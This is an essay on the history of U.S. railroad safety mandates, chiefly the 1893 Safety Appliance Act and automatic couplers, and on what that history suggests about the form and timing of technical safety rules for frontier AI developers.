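# Railroad safety mandates and what they suggest about technical safety rules for frontier AI

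## How a technical safety rule can speed or slow an industry

Railroad safety mandates are laws and regulations that require railroads to install and maintain protective equipment on their trains. U.S. federal mandates began with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, which required automatic couplers and power brakes. A safety appliance is any equipment on a car or locomotive that protects workers or passengers, including ladders and handholds as well as couplers and brakes. Later orders covered train control, equipment that can slow or stop a train when its engineer fails to.

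Governments now impose technical requirements on the makers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and they are considering more. Such a requirement can spread a good device through an industry years before firms would have adopted it on their own. It can also keep an early device in use long after engineers have something better. The long record of American railroads offers evidence about which kinds of requirement speed adoption and which delay improvement.

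The railroads' fleet grew from over 800,000 freight cars in 1885 to nearly 1.3 million in 1894, according to *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984). Trainmen ran the trains and coupled and braked the cars. In 1889, one in 117 of them died on the job and one in 12 was injured, according to figures that Mike Futhey cites on the website of a railroad workers' union. In 1886, railroads across most of the country reached a uniform track gauge, which turned hundreds of incompatible lines into a national system, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*. Railroads hauled one another's freight cars, a practice known as interchange, so a car from Maine had to be able to couple and brake with a car from Texas.

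The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887, administered federal railroad safety law until 1967, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) has done so since. There are more than 130 years of rules to examine, but no second American railroad network that differs only in its rules to use as a comparison.

### Kinds of requirement

A design requirement names the device, material or method that a firm must use. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese gives the example of a rule that requires a hazard warning sign with a certain color scheme. An inspector can check the sign quickly, and the firm doesn't have to work out how to comply. But the firm must install that sign even if it has a better one or the sign does no good in its workplace.

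A performance requirement states the result and leaves the means open, as when a city caps the smoke from a factory chimney and lets the owner choose between a filter and a cleaner fuel. American executive policy favors this form, and President Obama's 2011 order on regulation told agencies to use it whenever feasible (The Regulatory Review, *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*). But someone has to measure the result, and firms learn to pass the test without achieving it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that held emissions down in the official test and let them rise on the road. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, accepts the use of such rules but objects to treating them as a panacea.

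An interface standard specifies only the parts of a product that must work with other makers' products. The standard for household plugs, for example, covers the pins and the voltage but leaves the rest of a toaster's design to its maker. Berg (1988), writing about telecommunications, observed that a system of interdependent components needs either such standards or "gateway technologies", which are adapters of some kind.

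A process requirement obliges a firm to plan, test, document, report or undergo an audit, but does not specify the technical result. For example, food processors in many countries must identify where their product could become contaminated and plan how to control the danger. Regulators use process requirements when every plant is different and the result is hard to measure, but these rules can also produce documents that nobody reads.

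A technology-forcing rule requires something that does not yet exist in workable form, to make industry develop it. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90 percent cut in the main pollutants from new cars by the middle of the decade, although no carmaker then had a production-ready device that could achieve it. That order was also a performance requirement. A rule of almost any form can be technology-forcing, because the term describes how far the rule is ahead of existing engineering.

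Real rules mix these forms. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, cites Coglianese and two co-authors, who describe design and performance standards as end points of a spectrum. The forms differ largely in what rulemakers must know in advance. They need to know which device is right if they want to require one, or how to measure a result if they require that instead. For an interface standard, they need to know only where the parts meet, but a mistake there affects every product on both sides.

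### How a common deadline speeds adoption

Suppose that ten railroads of equal size exchange freight cars, and a new automatic coupler comes on the market. Fitting it to a whole fleet costs each railroad $55,000. The coupler works only when the adjoining car has one too. A railroad that converts its fleet saves $10,000 over the coupler's life for each of the other nine railroads that also converts. These figures are invented, and they ignore couplings between a railroad's own cars.

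| Other railroads already converted | Saving | Cost | Net result of converting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $55,000 | −$55,000 |
| 3 | $30,000 | $55,000 | −$25,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $55,000 | −$5,000 |
| 6 | $60,000 | $55,000 | +$5,000 |
| 9 | $90,000 | $55,000 | +$35,000 |

The first railroad to convert loses $55,000, so nobody tries. Once every railroad has converted, each is $35,000 better off than at the start and none wants to go back. Both situations are stable. The tipping point between them comes when six railroads have converted, because the seventh then gains by joining them and the rest follow. Economists call this a network effect, because the product becomes worth more to each user as others adopt it. Klemperer (2004), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, stresses that expectations are crucial and self-fulfilling when several outcomes are possible. If railroads expect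 the coupler to fail, they won't convert, and it will fail.

Now suppose Congress orders all ten railroads to convert by the same date, and they believe the deadline will hold. The bottom row of the table then applies to each railroad instead of the top one. Converting earns $35,000, even without counting the fine for refusing. Nobody ends up paying the fine, but it makes the deadline believable. A fine above $55,000 would persuade even a railroad that expected to convert alone.

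Setting one date for everyone helps in itself. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when an industry can change over only gradually, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the cost of incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". In the example, the first railroad to convert saves nothing until a second one follows, while the tenth gets the full saving from its first day, so each railroad would rather wait for others to convert.

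Freight brakes roughly followed this pattern. In 1889, by Usselman's figures, 23,540 of the nation's 25,665 passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8 percent of its freight cars. Usselman attributes much of the gap to interchange, which left companies less free than usual to judge new equipment for themselves. The freight fleet was also some forty times as large, the brake had technical problems on long freight trains, and public concern about safety had reached passenger trains first.

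Industries can also reach compatibility without a law. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe firms adopting a standard one by one, negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, or using converters. The railroads had a standards body, the Master Car Builders' Association (MCB), and Usselman found that most railroads equipped freight trains with air brakes only after they had developed ways to act together. Klemperer warns that consensus can be "painfully slow" when members want different outcomes.

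A legislator may struggle to tell why ten railroads refuse to convert, because refusal looks much the same from outside whatever the reason. If the saving in the example were halved to $5,000 for each other railroad converted, even universal conversion would save each company only $45,000 for its $55,000, and an order to convert would make all ten poorer. Conversion could still be worthwhile overall if the other $5,000 went to trainmen, who would keep their fingers and whose injuries had cost the company little. It would then be worth $90,000 per railroad to companies and workers together, but the companies still would not convert voluntarily. Setting a common date would not be enough to change that, and the fine for refusing would have to exceed the $10,000 that each company would lose by converting.

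Historians have debated whether railroads were right to wait before putting air brakes on freight trains. Albert Fishlow calculated in 1966 that air brakes raised productivity much less than innovations such as steel rails did, and suggested that waiting was rational. Usselman allows that this may be right in hindsight, but answers that managers at the time did not fully understand what the economic effects would be.

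### How a mandate holds a design in place

Suppose the deadline has passed, all ten railroads use the new coupler, and an engineer invents a second one that does not connect to the first. It costs the same $55,000 to fit, but saves a railroad $18,000 for each other railroad that uses it, compared with $10,000 for the first. If all ten railroads switched together, each would save $162,000 instead of $90,000 and come out $17,000 ahead after paying for the work. A railroad that switches alone pays $55,000 and gives up its $90,000 in savings, a loss of $145,000. The loss would have been $85,000 if only three other railroads used the first coupler, and $115,000 if six did. The loss from switching alone therefore grows with the installed base, the amount of equipment already in use.

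Growth makes a safety rule harder to time. Putting a new coupler on a car under construction costs only the difference in price, because the car needs some coupler anyway, whereas a finished car needs a second fitting. The American freight fleet grew by about half between 1885 and 1894. In an industry growing like that, each year of delay leaves more cars to refit, but each year after an early choice adds more cars with couplers that a better design will have to replace or work with.

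A market can lock in the first coupler as firmly as a law can. Lock-in occurs when a design persists because changing it costs too much or needs too many parties to act together, even when a better one exists. Economists disagree about how often a better one does exist. Their stock example is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that the rival Dvorak layout was much better; Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the details in 1990, and doubted that network effects matter much in general. Klemperer thinks this general doubt is probably a minority view. He adds that, whoever is right about keyboards, it is unclear what could have persuaded early typists to wait for something better. Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which an industry moves to a new standard too readily and strands the people who own the old equipment.

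If a law names the first coupler, switching to the second also carries the cost of amending the law. The ten railroads together would gain $170,000 from the second coupler, so they will stay with the first if an amendment takes $200,000 worth of lobbying, hearings and delay. Even a $20,000 amendment may fail, because no single railroad will spend $20,000 to gain $17,000, and each can hope that another will organize the campaign. Meanwhile, the law keeps the second coupler out of ordinary service unless a regulator grants a waiver, so the railroads may never learn that it saves $18,000. Ossification is lock-in that a hard-to-amend rule causes or deepens.

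But a legislature that readily amends its rules can end lock-in, because a second deadline would make all ten railroads adopt the second coupler, just as the first deadline made them adopt the first. A narrower rule can also reduce lock-in. If Congress had specified only the surfaces where two couplers meet, a railroad could have installed a stronger mechanism behind them and kept its full $90,000. Changing the surfaces themselves would still require every railroad to switch.

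The best evidence on how hard it is to amend a rule concerns rules written by federal agencies, rather than statutes. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that added procedures, required analyses and outside review had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. In *Justice Denied*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, McGarity (2013) said that an agency that has been through the expense of writing a rule "has every incentive to leave well enough alone". The law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reexamine its air quality standards every five years, but it has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit to push it. McGarity added that agencies also grow wary of experiments, since they may be unable to undo a trial rule that turns out badly.

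Other researchers looked for this paralysis and found little evidence of it. For *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) collected the rules that Interior Department agencies proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification was supposed to have begun. They judged the evidence for it mixed at best and fairly weak overall, since the agencies kept issuing many rules fairly quickly. For *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2017), including McGarity, studied how often agencies revised existing rules. Three agencies had revised 73 percent of the 183 rules studied at least once, often because the firms that had to obey the rules pressed for changes. The EPA had revised all 21 of its chemical-testing rules, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had revised 22 of 40 workplace standards.

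These findings conflict less than they seem to. McGarity concedes that routine rules get through reasonably well, and limits the complaint to high-stakes rules that firms will spend heavily to fight. Many of the revisions that Wagner and colleagues counted were minor. For couplers, a routine revision would correct a dimension on a drawing, while a high-stakes one would replace the device itself, which would mean refitting a million cars and putting a manufacturer out of business. The risk of ossification is therefore probably small for details that an agency can adjust and much larger for the central choice of device, especially when that choice is written into a statute that only Congress can change.

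### What a frontier AI developer does

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced systems in existence, so the models that qualify change over time. Frontier AI developers include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. To train a model, a developer uses thousands of specialized chips to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model can accurately predict enormous amounts of text and other data. The total amount of calculation is called training compute. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and tasks with checkable answers teaches the model to follow instructions and decline some of them. During and after training, staff and sometimes outside evaluators measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities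 such as help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and try to make it misbehave. After release, a developer that sells access while keeping the weights on its own machines can monitor how people use the model, change it or withdraw it, but weights published for anyone to download cannot be withdrawn. Developers have usually started work on the next model by the time they release one.

A rule can apply at any of these stages. Schuett and colleagues imagine a specific rule, a design requirement that developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors answers like the ones they preferred. At the other extreme is the principle that AI systems "should be safe and secure", which is not yet a performance requirement because it gives an inspector nothing to measure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, they write,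 but can quickly become outdated. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close oversight and becoming more specific over time. They state the assumptions behind this advice, including that many safety practices are still at an early stage and that developers are best placed to improve them, and accept that a reader who rejects those assumptions might reasonably want more rules from the start.

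## Automatic couplers and the Safety Appliance Act of 1893

Before the 1890s, most American freight cars coupled with an iron link and a pair of pins. Each end of a car had a heavy drawbar with a hollow pocket at its tip and a vertical hole through the top and bottom of the pocket. As two cars rolled together, a brakeman stood between them, guided an oval link into the approaching pocket and dropped a pin through the hole. To uncouple the cars, he stepped between them again and pulled the pin. The device was cheap, a blacksmith could mend it, and railroads kept it for roughly seventy years, according to a history by the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation.

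The brakeman guided the link into the pocket by hand, so his fingers were at its mouth when the cars met. Beside him were the deadwoods, heavy blocks that absorbed the impact. A survey of five railroads in 1879 found that the gap between these blocks ranged from 12½ inches on one line to 28 inches on another. Drawbars sat at different heights, so he often needed a bent link, and one railroad's pins might not fit another's holes. Some companies issued a notched wooden stick for guiding the link from a safer distance. A Wisconsin Central rulebook of 1878 prohibited coupling by hand wherever a man could use the stick. Crews widely ignored such rules because the stick was slow and railroads judged them by their speed.

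### Janney's coupler

Eli Janney, a dry-goods clerk in Virginia and former Confederate officer, patented a better device in April 1873. It resembles two hands hooked together by their curled fingers. The fingers on each car are a single piece, called the knuckle, which swings on a vertical pin. At least one knuckle has to be open when the cars meet. The impact swings it shut around the other, and a catch drops to lock it. Releasing the catch lets the knuckle swing open as the cars separate. Because the gripping faces are vertical, the coupler also works when one car rides somewhat higher than the other.

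With automatic couplers, nobody had to stand between the cars to join them. The guide *What are couplers?* explains that on some early knuckle couplers the release lever was still between the cars, so workers had to go there to uncouple them. Inventors later extended the lever to the side of the car.

Railroads soon accepted the coupler for passenger trains. The Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested it in 1874 and fitted it to 152 passenger cars within four years, but not to its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the coupler for passenger cars in 1876 but kept the link and pin on 13,697 freight cars, according to *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, in *Invention & Technology*. A passenger car rarely left its own railroad, so a company could choose its coupler without consulting anyone. Freight cars, however, moved between railroads.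 By 1890, between 17 and 45 percent of a major railroad's cars were on another company's track at any given moment, according to the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation. A railway economist wrote in 1887 that an automatic coupler would bring "no real benefit" until nearly every railroad used it.

Some makers cut a slot in the knuckle so that it would accept an old link and pin. The slot let converted cars couple to unconverted ones, but a man had to go between the cars to use it. A railroad that converted early therefore paid for new couplers and still exposed its trainmen to danger whenever the next car had the old type. Government lawyers later told the Supreme Court that link-and-pin couplers had caused deaths and injuries, especially when crews had to combine them with patent couplers that did not fit. Mixing the two types created dangers of its own, which is a reason to keep the changeover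 short.

Railroads also had too many couplers to choose from. Inventors held more than 900 car-coupler patents by 1875 and more than 4,000 by 1887. *Invention & Technology* attributes slow adoption to this abundance, because the officials in charge of cars tended to put off so large a task. Several state legislatures tried to narrow the choice by approving particular designs. Massachusetts approved five couplers and Michigan approved seven, but in each state none of the approved designs would connect with any of the others. Each coupler worked with others of its own kind, but these design requirements did not ensure the compatibility between designs that railroads needed to interchange cars.

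### A voluntary standard

The railroads' technical body, the MCB, raised the question of couplers at its meetings but postponed it year after year. In September 1885 it held a three-day trial of 42 competing designs in a freight yard in Buffalo, New York. Each had to couple on straight track and on sharp curves, connect with existing link-and-pin drawbars, and stay uncoupled when the crew wanted it to. Several broke, and one held so firmly that the crew needed a pinch bar to separate the cars. The committee sent twelve designs on to further trials in service. Six were improved versions of the link and six gripped along a vertical face, as Janney's did, and the two types were incompatible.

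In June 1886 the association still thought the companies' best policy was to wait and hope that an inventor would find a satisfactory answer, according to *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers*, in *Scientific American*. A year later it narrowed the choice to three vertical-face designs and recommended the Janney type, which held up best on curved and straight track and tolerated differences in height.

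The association had a rule against endorsing patented technology. In 1888 the holders of Janney's patent gave up their rights to the contour, the curved outline along which two couplers meet, and kept the rest. Any foundry could now make a coupler that would connect with Janney's without paying a fee. Webb, in *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, writes that all the automatic couplers then in use had the same essential outline and differed only in how they worked behind it and how they attached to the car. Rolly Martin Country's *1908* (2025), a post on a railroad history blog, reproduces a 1908 engineering manual's illustrations of some of the hundred or so makes that had appeared by then. The contour was a very narrow interface standard that left a great deal of room for competition, but it also meant that repair shops had to find parts for a hundred or so makes of coupler.

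Adoption was still slow. In 1888 fewer than a tenth of the nation's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers of any kind, and in 1890 less than 14 percent had the MCB type. These figures suggest that free access to the design was not enough to bring about rapid adoption. They do not prove that voluntary adoption had failed, because two years is a short trial for a standard, given how long a freight car lasts.

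### How southern railroads changed their gauge without a law

Railroads could sometimes carry out a large joint conversion without an order from Congress. In the early 1880s most southern track had rails five feet apart, while nearly all the rest of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. Where the two widths met, workers had to unload the freight or hoist every car and change its wheels. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the South converted. The main southern carriers belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed prices and shared out traffic. Its member railroads decided to convert in July 1885 and settled the dates in February 1886. On May 31 they stopped their trains, and over the next 36 hours workers moved one rail three inches inward along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge was half an inch wider than the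 national standard, close enough for trains to run through.

The work cost at least $1.2 million by Gross's estimate. One large railroad, the Louisville & Nashville, spent the equivalent of 37 percent of its net income for the year. Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the companies a place to agree and a staff to enforce their agreements, and by holding freight rates up so that they could recover what they had spent. Rates hardly changed after the conversion. On the shorter routes, the railroads' average share of traffic rose from 40 percent to 56 percent at the expense of steamships, while the total shipped did not measurably increase.

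It is less certain that the railroads needed a cartel for this. Gross says only that the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without collusion or mergers. Other regions had already given up their nonstandard gauges by the early 1880s, and two big southern lines had converted on their own, in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their neighbors.

The coupler was a harder case than the southern gauge change in almost every respect. Cartel members owned most of the track that had to be moved, whereas freight cars travelled all over the country and belonged to hundreds of companies. By 1885 the choice of gauge was no longer in dispute in the South. The railroads also kept the gains from a uniform gauge, while much of the benefit of a safer coupler went to trainmen. Congress soon outlawed the southern method as well, banning the pooling of traffic in 1887 and combinations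 in restraint of trade in 1890.

### The campaign for a federal law

Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer and part-time preacher, joined Iowa's railroad commission in 1883. The commission's previous report had regretted the deaths of trainmen but supposed they were an inevitable part of the job. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (1903), which he wrote from memory, Coffin recalled sending a letter about the casualties to every religious and family newspaper in the country, more than two thousand in a single day. He addressed the MCB's conventions, drafted a coupler and brake law that Iowa enacted in 1890, and then went to Washington.

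Coffin also described overhearing a railroad official explain why the companies were paying for expensive brake trials in the 1880s. The official expected the public to force a law on them soon, covering both couplers and brakes, and said, "we want to know what it will be safe to buy." Coffin had good reason to remember the remark and may have embellished it. If his account is accurate, some of the industry's voluntary work before 1893 was preparation for a mandate, which makes voluntary and mandated work harder to separate than the dates suggest.

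President Benjamin Harrison asked Congress for legislation in four successive annual messages, and in the last, in 1892, he reported that railroads were using 47 styles of coupler. Coffin's first bill died in the House. The chairman of the committee that backed it stood all night with the bill in his hand, but the Speaker, Thomas Reed, never recognized him. At the hearings on the next bill, many railroad presidents and general managers appeared in opposition. Most conceded that automatic couplers were desirable and said they would install them as fast as they could get them, but they objected to being required to do so. Coffin found southern companies the most hostile, with some openly promising to defeat the bill even if it cost them thousands of dollars. Opponents estimated that the reforms would cost $25 million to $30 million, and railroad lobbyists told legislators that the bill would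 bankrupt the industry.

Accounts differ on how strongly the unions supported safety legislation. McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, a centenary history for the FRA, says they strongly favored it, whereas *Invention & Technology* calls them surprisingly passive. Coffin's own account falls between the two. He wrote that the railroad brotherhoods passed strong resolutions for a law after he went to their conventions, and that the resolutions were very helpful in Congress.

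By the mid-1880s several states had passed conflicting safety laws, and a car that crossed state lines could not easily satisfy them all. McDonald writes that this led part of the industry to join state governments in urging a national standard. The House approved the final text of the act by 181 votes to 85, and Harrison signed it on March 2, 1893, two days before leaving office.

### What the act required

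The statute, whose official title begins *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, has eight sections and fills little more than a page. Under Section 2, from January 1, 1898, a railroad could not use any car in interstate traffic unless the car had "couplers coupling automatically by impact" that workers could uncouple without going between the ends of the cars. Strictly, the act mandated this result and not a particular design. It mentions neither Janney nor the MCB's contour, although many writers, including Vantuono in *Mechanical focus*, say that it mandated the Janney coupler.

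Section 2 is therefore a good example of a performance requirement. An inspector could test compliance by pushing two cars together and seeing whether anyone had to step between them. Because the test was the same as ordinary use, it left little room for cheating like Volkswagen's. The second half of the sentence also demanded more than some early knuckle couplers could do, because their release levers were in the wrong place. But the law did not require a new invention, since a working coupler had existed for twenty years and the industry had already picked it.

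Section 4 required secure handholds on the ends and sides of every car from July 1, 1895, unless the ICC ordered otherwise. This was a loose design requirement, since Congress named the device but did not specify its size or number.

Section 5 dealt with the height of drawbars, which had to match closely enough for couplers to engage. It gave the American Railway Association, a body of railroad companies, ninety days to choose a standard height and the maximum variation allowed between loaded and empty cars. If the association failed, the ICC had to choose before July 1894. The association chose 34½ inches above the rail for ordinary track and allowed a variation of three inches. The ICC adopted those figures on June 6, 1893, about three months after the act, and they became compulsory in July 1895. Congress left the details of this interface standard to the people who knew the equipment,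 and the threat of an ICC decision kept them from putting it off as the MCB had done with couplers.

Under section 6 of the Act, a railroad owed $100 for each violation, and the ICC had to report any violation it learned of to federal prosecutors, who would sue. The opponents' cost estimate of $25 million to $30 million comes to about $25 to $30 for each of the roughly one million freight cars of the time. One successful suit would therefore have cost a railroad more than equipping the car properly, even if the true cost were three times the estimate. Section 7 let the ICC extend the deadline for any railroad "upon full hearing and for good cause."

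Section 8 changed who paid for accidents. Under the common law, a worker who knew of a danger and stayed in the job had generally assumed the risk and could not recover damages if it hurt him. Congress removed that defense for anyone injured by a car, locomotive or train in unlawful use, even if the worker had known about the violation and kept working. The section made an unconverted car a financial liability to its owner without itself requiring any equipment, and it gave every injured trainman a reason to report a violation that the ICC's few inspectors might never see.

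### Seven years to comply

A severe depression began within months of the act. According to figures McDonald reproduces, railroads employed 179,636 trainmen in 1893 and 157,731 in 1895, and the number did not pass its 1893 level until 1900. A railroad losing traffic buys few new cars, which are the cheapest to equip.

In October 1897 the ICC invited petitions for more time. Each railroad that applied had to post a notice at its terminals and junctions and print another in a newspaper. On December 23, nine days before the deadline, the commission gave the petitioners two more years and required them to report every six months on how much of their equipment they had converted. The government's *Monthly Catalog* lists this order as *Extension of time to comply with sec. 1 and 2*. The reports were a process requirement, which the commission added as a condition of the extension. By December 1,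 1899, it had used them to compile a *Comparative statement of freight cars equipped with safety appliances* covering the previous two years.

The railroads came back that month and asked for at least another year. The president of the conductors' union told the hearing that some companies that were now fully equipped had insisted two years earlier that they needed at least five years to finish. On December 21 the commission granted the railroads seven more months, in an order listed as *Application of railroad companies for further extension of time*.

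| Date | Deadline or progress |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Less than 8 percent of railroad equipment has automatic couplers |
| July 1, 1895 | Handholds and the standard drawbar height become compulsory |
| January 1, 1898 | Original coupler deadline, already extended by two years |
| Mid-1898 | 68 percent of cars have safety couplers |
| January 1, 1900 | Second deadline, already extended by seven months |
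| August 1, 1900 | The coupler requirement takes full effect |
| 1910 | 99.3 percent of equipment has automatic couplers |

The first and last percentages come from Webb, and the 1898 figure comes from *Invention & Technology*. Some later accounts are wrong about the deadlines. McDonald gives July 1, 1895, as the general deadline, but the statute applies that date only to handholds and drawbar height. *Invention & Technology* and the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation credit Congress with the extensions, but the ICC granted them under section 7 of the act.

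The commission had no good option in December 1897. If nearly a third of cars still lacked the couplers six months after the original deadline, enforcing that date would have meant idling those cars or prosecuting their owners every day for moving freight. Yet the extension made the deadline less credible, since railroads that had paid for couplers early saw slower ones get two more years. The second extension was shorter than the railroads wanted, which may have persuaded the remaining ones that there would not be a third.

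It is hard to tell how much of the conversion Congress caused. Freight trains were getting longer and heavier, and Webb judged the link and pin inadequate for the new equipment as well as dangerous. Longer trains needed air brakes, which worked badly with the slack in link couplers. So railroads would probably have replaced the link and pin eventually for their own reasons. But adoption was still below a tenth in 1888, fifteen years after Janney's patent, and it reached about two-thirds in the next ten years, though the industry was in a depression for half of that time. The legal deadline is the most likely reason the change came when it did. It probably mattered most for the last cars to be converted, whose owners were poor, ran only short distances, or leased cars to railroads and employed no trainmen themselves.

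### The 1903 amendment and the courts

On August 5, 1900, four days after the requirement took full effect, a Southern Pacific brakeman named Johnson had to couple a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. The locomotive had a Janney coupler, and the dining car had a Miller hook, an older automatic coupler for passenger trains. Each type coupled automatically with its own kind but not with the other, so Johnson went between the locomotive and the car. The bumpers crushed his hand, and surgeons amputated it above the wrist.

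A federal appeals court ruled against him. It reasoned that the coupler requirement did not cover locomotives, that the dining car was not in interstate traffic while it stood on a siding, and that both vehicles had automatic couplers, which was all section 2 required. That reading would have given the act the same defect as the Massachusetts list.

Congress amended the act on March 2, 1903, before the Supreme Court ruled. From that September, the coupler requirement covered all trains, locomotives, tenders and cars on any railroad engaged in interstate commerce, and on railroads in the territories and the District of Columbia. It applied whether or not the two couplers were of the same make or type. The amendment also closed a loophole that McDonald describes, which had allowed railroads that ran within a single state but exchanged cars with interstate lines to dispute whether the act covered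 them.

In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), the Supreme Court held that the original act had always meant the same thing, and sent the case back for a new trial. Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that Congress had required no particular design, but that "whatever the devices used they were to be effectively interchangeable." This reading made section 2 a performance requirement that implied an interface standard, because a coupler was only guaranteed to work with any other car if it was built to the outline the other cars had. Congress never had to write that outline into law, so the railroads could in principle have switched together to another. In practice, a railroad that tried an incompatible coupler on cars it exchanged with other railroads would now break the law with every car it sent out.

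The drawbar standard reached the Court four years later, in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Taylor* (1908). George Taylor, a brakeman, had died in the Indian Territory between two cars, one with an automatic coupler and the other with a link and pin. The coupler requirement was not yet in force, so his family's case rested on the difference in height between the drawbars, which witnesses estimated at one to four inches. The railroad argued that Congress could not delegate lawmaking to a railway association. It also argued that it had taken reasonable care by supplying the crew with metal wedges to raise a sagging drawbar.

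The Court rejected both arguments. It upheld the delegation in a few lines and held that the act had replaced the ordinary duty of reasonable care with an absolute one. If the drawbar was at the wrong height, the railroad was liable for the resulting injury however careful it had been. Justice William Moody answered the complaint that this was harsh by saying that somebody had to bear the hardship of an injury, and that Congress could sensibly place it on those with some control over the cause. The railroad still won a reversal, because the trial judge had told the jury that the drawbar of a fully loaded car must be exactly 31½ inches high, when the standard allowed any height from 31½ to 34½ inches.

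That August, a federal appeals court applied the same rule to couplers in *United States v. Atchison, T. & S. F. Ry. Co.* (1908), holding that a railroad had an absolute duty to keep them in working order and that reasonable efforts were no defense. A railroad could therefore violate the act years after installing a compliant coupler, if the release lever had jammed and a brakeman had to reach in.

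## What the accident figures show about the 1893 Act

By the time the courts settled how strictly railroads must maintain their couplers, the ICC had sixteen years of figures on trainmen hurt while using them. McDonald reproduces these figures from a trade journal, the *Railway Age Gazette*. The workforce grew by 57 percent over the period, so comparing years requires rates rather than counts. In 1893, 310 of the 179,636 trainmen died while coupling or uncoupling cars, a rate of 1.73 per thousand.

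| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1895 | 157,731 | 189 | 6,077 | 1.20 | 38.5 |
| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1898 | 170,708 | 182 | 5,290 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
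| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
| 1903 | 253,660 | 211 | 3,023 | 0.83 | 11.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1905 | 265,175 | 217 | 3,316 | 0.82 | 12.5 |
| 1906 | 285,556 | 266 | 3,590 | 0.93 | 12.6 |
| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 0.86 | 12.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

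Most of the fall in the death rate came before the law required any automatic couplers. The rate dropped from 1.73 in 1893 to 0.91 in 1897, the last year before the original deadline. This drop made up about four-fifths of the total fall between 1893 and 1908, and more than half of the total came in 1894 alone. After 1897 the rate showed no clear trend. It reached a low of 0.63 in 1902 but rose to 1.06 in 1904, higher than in 1897, although the coupler requirement had been in full force for more than three years.

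Injuries match the deadlines better than deaths do. They also fell early, from 48.7 per thousand trainmen to 29.1 by 1897, and then hardly changed for two years. Between 1899 and 1901, as railroads fitted the last cars, the rate dropped from 28.3 to 11.4, and through 1908 it never rose above 13.8. Averaging over several years removes some of the noise. Between 1894–1900 and 1901–1908, average annual deaths per thousand trainmen fell by a fifth, from 1.03 to 0.83, and injuries fell by about three-fifths, from 31.2 to 12.2.

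The difference may arise because the coupler prevented hand injuries more effectively than deaths. Trainmen still went between cars to free a jammed lever or join the brake hoses, and the wheels could kill a man who fell there.

McDonald thinks the safety appliance laws clearly saved many lives, but the estimate of how many depends heavily on the starting year. At the 1893 death rate, 486 trainmen would have died in coupling accidents in 1908 instead of 198, a difference of 288. At the 1897 rate, the difference is only 59. There were about 10,600 fewer injuries in 1908 than there would have been at the 1893 rate, and about 5,100 fewer than at the 1897 rate, a large improvement from either starting year.

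### Why the rates fell

The drop in 1894 is too sudden for new couplers to explain, since railroads would have had to convert a large part of their fleets during a collapse in traffic. The depression is a likelier cause. Railroads cut almost 20,000 trainmen that year, probably starting with the least experienced, and those who stayed probably had fewer cars to couple each day. The economist Mark Aldrich notes in an encyclopedia history of American workplace safety that in later decades, too, safety worsened in booms, when companies worked their equipment to the limit and labor turnover rose.

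The table allows a rough check on this. In another slump, in 1908, railroads cut 36,000 trainmen and the death rate fell by 18 percent, even though hardly any cars were left to convert. A slump by itself can apparently lower the rate a good deal, though the fall in 1894 was larger, at 34 percent. The ICC's published comparison of 1893 with 1908 therefore overstates the Act's effect, because 1893 was a busy year and 1908 was a slack one.

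Between 1899 and 1901, the number of people injured in coupling fell from 5,055 to 2,377. The depression cannot explain this drop, because traffic was recovering and railroads took on 30,000 more trainmen over the same period.

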